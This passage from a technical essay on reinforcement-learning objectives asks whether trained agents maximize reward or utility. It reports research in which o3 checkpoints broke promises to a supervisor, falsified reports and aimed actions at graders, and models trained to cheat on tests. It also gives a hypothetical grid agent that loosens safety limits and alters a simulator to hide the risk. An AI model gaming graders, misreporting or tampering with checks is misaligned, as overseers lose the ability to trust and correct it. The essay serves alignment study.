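*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds that squared-loss objectives of the Kimi type are generally biased away from their intended target. They fit $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}})$ to the reward minus a baseline, but an exact fit gives probabilities that sum to 1 for only one baseline, which is usually not the mean reward. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the target probability of the better response is 0.731, but using the mean reward as the baseline gives about 0.714.

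Kimi K2.5's training also alternates between two reward functions, so no single one describes all of it. In some phases, a right answer earns its reward regardless of length. In others, if the model already solves the problem often enough, the answer must also stay within a length budget. Alternating this way shortened an earlier Kimi model's output by 25–30% with little effect on performance.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, also leaves out the division and has no KL penalty. The developers explain that a reference model would not have fitted into the memory of their two processors. Their objective therefore partly reflects their hardware, and the missing penalty does not show that they were unconcerned about how far training moved the model. They also ignore responses that reach the maximum length, so an unfinished answer does not count as a wrong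 one.

For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models, using GRPO for the reinforcement-learning stage. It then combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a single model learns to imitate the specialists on text it generates itself. Distillation rewards agreement with the specialists, so the specialists were trained directly to maximize the success rate, and the released model only indirectly.

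### Reading an objective off a training method

The formula that introduces a method may not be what its updates increase. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, to stop a model from always producing the same one. The expectation of $r/p$ is the plain sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes, which the policy cannot change as long as every outcome stays possible. But if the update treats $r/p$ as a fixed weight, it follows the slope of $\sum r\log p$, which is highest when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. A designer can check a method as follows:

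1. Write down the average update for one prompt or state, treating as fixed whatever the program treats as fixed, and find the function whose slope it follows. If the update is $w(p)\nabla p$, the objective is the integral of $w$.
2. List every term added to the reward, such as entropy, divergence, length or format, with its weight relative to the scale of the rewards. For a divergence, note the order of the two models and whether the reference moves.
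3. Check whether a response's reward depends on other responses in the group.
4. Find out which data the program skips or clips, and use the actual group size instead of the large-group formula.
5. Compare two policies and an equal mixture of them. If the mixture does not score halfway between the two, the objective is not the expected return of any fixed reward on single histories.
6. Look for later training stages with a different objective, and for the rule that decides when training stops.

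## Judging whether a trained agent is a utility maximizer

A trained agent may not maximize the expected total reward, or any utility at all, even if the reward expresses the designer's goal and training raises that total without an entropy bonus or any other addition that changes the objective. The Markov Reward Theorem can't settle whether it does, because the theorem starts from preferences that someone already has and derives numbers that represent them. These preferences are usually the designer's, and Pitis names the designer as their source in his axioms. Training produces a set of parameters, and none of the axioms is about parameters. A dispatcher's preferences can therefore satisfy all five axioms even if the robot keeps driving into a wall.

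We could instead apply the theorem to the agent's own preferences, if it has any. Completeness, independence and the other axioms would then be claims about the agent that need evidence, because assuming them means assuming most of the conclusion that the agent is a utility maximizer.

### A reward for every policy

On a weak reading, an agent is a utility maximizer if there is some reward for which its behaviour is optimal. Every deterministic policy $\pi$ meets this condition. We can simply use the reward

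$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Any deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward of 1 when the agent takes the action $\pi$ would take and 0 otherwise. No return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ under this reward, and $\pi$ achieves that maximum. For example, a robot with a jammed wheel that turns in circles forever is optimal, with a return of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. If the policy chooses at random, a constant reward makes it optimal because all policies then have the same return. Skalse and Abate call the problem of finding a reward "rather trivial" if a task is just one desired policy.

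This reward is a copy of the policy. In a town with 1,000 junctions and four directions at each, the reward and the policy each take 2,000 bits to write down, and the reward can't be used to predict the robot's direction at a junction where nobody has watched the robot. A reward of 10 at the customer's door is a single entry. Together with a map, it can be used to predict the robot's direction at all 1,000 junctions and the detour it will take if a road closes.

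### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), pointed out that many rewards always fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

In the errand example, suppose we see the robot take the yard. Let $c$ be its unknown reward for a delivery and $d$ its reward for ending up in the ditch. With a discount of 0.7, the yard is worth $0.8c + 0.2d$ and the street is worth $0.7c$, so the yard is optimal whenever

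$$0.1c + 0.2d \ge 0.$$

The dispatcher's numbers, $c = 10$ and $d = 0$, satisfy this. So do $c = 0$ and $d = 1$, which describe a robot that wants to be in the ditch, and $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, which describe one that also dislikes deliveries. Ng and Russell chose among such candidates by preferring small rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. The behaviour doesn't support this preference, though it is a sensible rule of thumb.

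A second environment helps more. If the ditch widens until only three crossings in ten succeed, and the robot switches to the street, then $0.7c$ must be at least $0.3c + 0.7d$. Unless both rewards are zero, the two conditions together require $c$ to be positive. If $c = 10$, $d$ must be between −5 and about 5.7. The switch rules out a robot whose goal is to end up in the ditch, but the size of $d$ is still uncertain.

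All of this assumes that the robot chooses well for whatever reward it has. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in 2018 and proved a "no free lunch" theorem for inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that maximizes a reward behaves the same in every environment as one that minimizes the negative of that reward. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such alternatives. Pitis cites the result to show that without strong assumptions about preferences, past behaviour implies little about future behaviour. Choosing between these two descriptions does not affect predictions, but it matters for working out what would serve the interests of the agent, or of a person if the method is applied to people.

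### Predictions, lotteries and devalued outcomes

The claim that an agent maximizes utility is informative if one fairly simple utility function predicts the agent's choices in environments that we did not use to fit the function. The predictions need not be perfect. Skalse and Abate note that finding the best policy is often impossible in complex environments, so even an agent with a clear aim will make mistakes. The utility function is a useful description of the agent if it predicts new choices better than rival descriptions, such as a list of habits.

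Choices between lotteries provide a more specific test. Suppose a robot can either deliver a parcel late for certain or take a gamble that delivers it on time or loses it. The robot takes the gamble when the chance of on-time delivery is 80% but refuses when it is 65%. If on time has a utility of 1 and lost has a utility of 0, late must have a utility between 0.65 and 0.8. An even chance of on time or late then has an expected utility between 0.825 and 0.9, so the robot should prefer a 95% chance of on time and a 5% chance of lost to that even chance. If it doesn't, no utility function over these three outcomes fits its choices. We also have to know what probabilities the robot assigns to the outcomes, because a robot that overestimates its skill at crossing yards can look reckless when it has only misjudged its chance of success.

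Animal psychologists use another test, called devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Experimenters then feed it the pellets elsewhere and make it ill afterward, so that it no longer wants them. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn anything new about the pellets during the test. If it presses less than rats whose pellets kept their value, its pressing depended on what it expected to get, and if it presses just as much, the pressing was a habit. Abel and Ho describe a version in which experimenters move the water in a maze. A rat that stops going to the old place with minimal further training shows evidence of a goal.

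Two artificial agents that behave identically in training can choose differently after a reward changes. In the earlier example of working and investing, with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose one agent stores only the values of its actions, 18 for investing and 17.2 for working. The other stores where each action leads and what reward it gives, and calculates the values when it chooses. Both invest. Now suppose state B stops giving reward, and the agents can learn this before they return there. The second agent recalculates, finds that investing is worth 0 and working forever is worth 10, and works. The first agent's stored values change only through its own experience, so it invests again.

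Passing this test shows that the agent's behaviour depends on the value of one outcome, but not that the agent compares all outcomes on one scale or weighs them by their probabilities. An agent can therefore have goals without having a utility function.

### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that people misdescribe what reward does in training. The REINFORCE method changes the parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

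$$r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The reward $r$ is a multiplier that determines how strongly the update reinforces whatever computation produced the action. The agent need not receive the reward as an input or represent it.

Turner's example is a robot that gets a reward for putting away trash. Training might teach it to run a particular grabbing routine when a trash detector activates near the centre of its visual field, a rule that Betley (2026) quotes at second hand in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*. A robot with many such rules would collect a lot of reward without thinking about reward. Turner added that an agent that has never pressed its own reward button has never been reinforced for pressing it. If the agent understood what the button did, it might avoid pressing it, much as a person may refuse a highly addictive drug to keep caring about other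 things.

The argument is right that what an agent aims at can differ from what training reinforces, but it doesn't show that the two usually differ by much. One of three good replies is that some agents do calculate with reward. A program that learns to predict rewards and then searches for the plan with the highest predicted total is built to aim at predicted reward, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

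A second reply is that training selects for reward-seeking, because it strengthens whatever tends to raise the reward, and trying to get reward tends to raise it in almost any environment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that getting reward is a simple goal that leads to good training behaviour without unnecessary intermediate reasoning. However, these considerations support a family of related aims rather than reward-seeking in particular. An agent that wanted above all to be deployed, for example, would also have reason to score well in training.

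The third reply concerns language models, which are trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and test suites before their own reinforcement learning starts. They don't have to press a button by accident to detect that something is scoring them.

### Traits that spread with reward

Selection can make a trait more common even when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers include a remark about how a grader would check them. Answers with the remark are right 60% of the time, and the others are right 40% of the time. If we train the model to imitate only its right answers, the share with the remark rises from 50% to $0.30/0.50 = 60\%$. If the success rates stay the same, another round raises it to 69%.

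This is an instance of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the change in a trait's average equals its covariance with relative fitness. Here the trait's covariance with the reward is 0.05, and dividing by the average reward of 0.5 gives the rise of ten percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a small table of actions trained with GRPO. A hidden quality variable determined the reward, and the experimenters made a separate trait correlate with quality. With the same reward function, the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. Its trajectory matched the one calculated from the equation. The trait could not spread if no action displayed it.

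That last result fits Turner's point about the button, and the others show how an aim could spread without anyone rewarding it directly. But the toy policy has no aims, so the experiment confirms only the math of selection. It doesn't show whether reasoning about graders correlates with reward in a given training run.

### CoinRun

The best-known early demonstration that an agent's aim can differ from its reward used CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles. Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

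A reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end fitted the training levels equally well, so the trained agent's behavior on those levels was ambiguous in the way Ng and Russell described. The result rules out the claim that the agent simply maximized its chance of getting the coin. It isn't evidence against utility maximization, because an agent that maximized its chance of reaching the end would behave the same way. An agent with only two habits, running right and jumping over obstacles, would also behave this way. The network was tiny by current standards and had learned a single game, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

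### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training on more varied levels corrected the agent in CoinRun, but more variety may not correct a model that aims at the grader's approval. If the model correctly predicts the grader's judgments, it earns full reward in every environment the designer adds, so training never penalizes it.

Training in more varied environments may even encourage such an aim. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates, split evenly among the environments, and tricks learned in one environment are useless in the others. With ten environments, the model practises each set of tricks for 1,000 updates, but with 1,000 environments it practises each for only ten. A strategy that works everywhere, such as working out what the grader will check, gets all 10,000 updates in both cases. For a fixed amount of computation, more variety therefore favours the general strategy.

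*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. These measurements are meant partly to test the qualitative arguments that still dominate discussion of how traits spread.

Varied training favours reward-seeking only if the strategy appears in some of the model's early responses, earns more reward than local tricks do, and improves in other environments when practised in one. Each condition may or may not hold. Variety also favours other strategies that work nearly everywhere, such as reading instructions carefully and doing arithmetic well. A designer who knows only that training was varied can therefore expect general strategies, but cannot conclude that reward-seeking is among them.

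### Opposed beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking in language models, defined as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developer's intentions behave identically. To tell them apart, the experiment has to change the model's beliefs about the grader, much as a devaluation experiment changes the value of the food.

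Højmark and colleagues gave models beliefs about what the grader wants by training them further on made-up documents such as news articles, memos and papers, with about 4,600 for each belief. The documents described what somebody prefers and never how AI models behave, because a model could otherwise imitate the behaviour it read about. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wants would not work well, because capable models may recognize a test and respond to that.

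Changing one belief was not enough either, because a model that learns that graders like double quotation marks in code may infer that users like them too, and use them for that reason. One copy of the model therefore learned from its documents that the grader wants double quotes and users want single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is how much more often the first copy uses double quotes than the second. A positive difference means that the grader's supposed preference has more influence than the users'.

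To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party (the grader, users, or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the difference between grader and users was 81 percentage points. Results for the version trained to please users were less clear, and on three of four sets of tasks it leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this version was trained too weakly, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it means the measure is better at showing changes between versions of a model than at establishing a zero point.

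They then applied the method to four successive checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that developed its capabilities without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence relative to every other party grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The differences within pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. Later checkpoints are therefore unlikely to have merely become better at absorbing documents, since that should have affected all pairs. The rise was strong on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

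The next experiment was about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could then finish the task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
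| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it read any documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty. The 9% is more informative because it shows that the late checkpoint could keep its promise, and mostly did when it believed the grader would reward this. Results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports.

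Training models to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These are the best current data on whether reinforcement learning can make a model aim at reward, and they contradict strong versions of Turner's thesis, which hold that this hardly happens. But they don't show that the late checkpoint maximizes expected reward. The tests covered a few kinds of task, mostly coding, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on particular inputs. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. These two models could behave very differently if no grader had power over them.

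It is also unclear whether the o3 result generalizes. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the o3 result, since the model and training were different, but it is evidence against the view that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking.

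Højmark and colleagues report that on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Such an intervention is stronger evidence than a transcript, because whether a model mentions graders does not reliably show whether thinking about them affects its actions.

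### Do language models have coherent preferences?

A model could also have a utility function over ordinary outcomes that is unrelated to its grader. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for one by asking language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, such as gifts, events and policies. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility and some random variation, so answers are divided when two outcomes have similar averages.

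Larger models gave more consistent answers, with fewer circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries, and found that the fitted utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes in larger models. This finding bears directly on the vNM axioms. It also goes beyond the trivial reward, which only lists past choices and so implies nothing about new lotteries. They also reported disturbing exchange rates. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that lives in some countries were worth several times as much as lives in others.

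Critics have objected mainly that the questions force a model to pick A or B, with no way to indicate indifference or the lack of a view. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) added a neutral answer to the comparison of lives in a case study in *Randomness, Not Representation*, and GPT-4o mostly chose it. Averaging over both orders also hides position bias. A model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome 50% of the time, so the fitted utility is the same for both.

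The test from the walk and breakfast example addresses both problems. If the experimenters slightly improve one of the tied outcomes, a truly indifferent model should reliably switch to it. For the exchange rates, the experimenters should also vary the wording and the possible answers, and report only the results that hold across these variations.

Even answers that pass these tests would be answers to hypothetical questions. Human writing contains many consistent comparisons, such as that \$1,000 is better than \$10, and a model that has learned to continue such writing will reproduce them. The same utilities may not predict what the model does when it books a trip or edits a program. Mazeika and colleagues found some agreement between fitted utilities and free-form answers, which is a step toward testing this, but those answers are still only what the model writes about choices. The study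 therefore supports the claim that larger models' stated preferences are more coherent, but gives much weaker support to the claim that utilities govern their actions.

### A capable maximizer of the wrong reward

Whether a trained agent is a maximizer matters for safety because a very capable maximizer of a slightly wrong reward might do great harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result of this kind. In its model, the designer's true reward $r^*$ and the agent's proxy reward $\hat r$ depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. The agent knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

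One definition of catastrophe compares an agent's performance with two baselines. An agent that follows a policy chosen without any information is useless but fairly harmless, like a robot with random settings that falls over and lies still. An agent that very competently maximizes a random reward function may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. In this model, the danger comes from competence. In one hypothetical example, an agent that runs an electricity grid has to reduce the number of outages. It loosens the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the risk.

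The theorem gives the least information about $r^*$ that the proxy must contain for a perfect maximizer to stay above the threshold. In the simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability $p_{\text{safe}}$, independently of the others, and safe outcomes have a true reward of 1 and the rest 0. Let $p_{\text{att}}$ be the probability that the agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. Then

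$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, p_{\text{safe}}\big),$$

where the left-hand side is the information in bits and the KL divergence compares two yes-or-no variables with those probabilities.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and we want the agent to be safe at least half the time. The KL divergence between a 1/2 and a 1/1000 chance of safety is about 4 bits, so the proxy must contain at least about four million bits about the true reward. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least about four million comparisons. The factor of a million arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy needs a long list of alternatives to put a safe outcome at the top of whatever set the agent chooses from.

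Independence between outcomes is a very strong assumption, because it means an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues therefore also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups with the same reward, and $p_{\text{att}}$ refers to a group. They argue that the factor will still be large, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are about equally attainable, so that an unattainable outcome belongs to an unattainable group. A broad group such as "the grid works and nobody is hurt" will usually contain something the agent can achieve. Its $p_{\text{att}}$ is then close to 1, and the bound falls to about 4 bits. A safe reward could still be hard to specify, since this is only a lower bound, but the theorem would no longer show that it is. Whether the result applies to real systems depends mostly on how well they generalize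 from what people tell them.

The paper also shows that a limited agent can benefit from a poor proxy. Suppose a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies, and some of those policies are better than others in the true environment. Then for any positive information budget, some combination of proxy and penalty lets the agent do better than those policies on average. The result supports the KL penalties and early stopping that developers already use, though it doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be. Another remedy is to keep learning people's preferences while the agent acts, so that the proxy is no longer fixed in advance.

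None of this is evidence that any existing model is a utility maximizer, because the theorem assumes a perfect one and derives what follows. The conclusion doesn't hold for an agent made of narrow habits, like Turner's trash robot, although such an agent can fail in other ways. Whether it applies to the late o3 checkpoint depends on how much of the model's behaviour, and over how wide a range of situations, follows from a single objective that it pursues competently.

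### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Supported judgement | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward is known | which behaviour training tended to strengthen | whether the agent represents reward at all |
| Behaviour is near-optimal in training | the agent is competent in those environments | aim or habit, and which aim |
| Choices change sensibly in new environments | some candidate rewards are wrong | rewards that agree in every tested environment |
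| Behaviour changes when an outcome loses its value | the agent acts partly for that outcome | whether it ranks all outcomes on one scale |
| Answers about lotteries fit one utility | stated preferences are coherent | whether the same utility predicts actions |
| Opposed beliefs about the grader change behaviour | the grader's approval influences choices on those tasks | whether approval is an end or a means |
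| Suppressing an internal representation changes behaviour | the representation contributes to the behaviour | what it does in other situations |

The entries in the middle column are much narrower than "the agent maximizes utility". The data for the late o3 checkpoint support the claim that its beliefs about the grader had a large effect on its actions in several kinds of coding and honesty tasks, and a larger effect than earlier in training. The data for the biggest models in *Utility Engineering* support the claim that one set of utilities summarizes most forced choices between described outcomes. No published experiment has yet fitted a single utility function to one model's choices and then used it to predict that model's actions across unfamiliar tasks, including tasks with lotteries and devalued outcomes.

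Anyone making the stronger claim about a particular agent should therefore name the utility function, list the environments in which it correctly predicted the agent's choices, and say which simpler description it outperformed. An engineer may still find it convenient to call a delivery robot a maximizer of expected deliveries. That description is harmless while the robot stays on roads like those it was tested on, but elsewhere it is a prediction that needs its own evidence.
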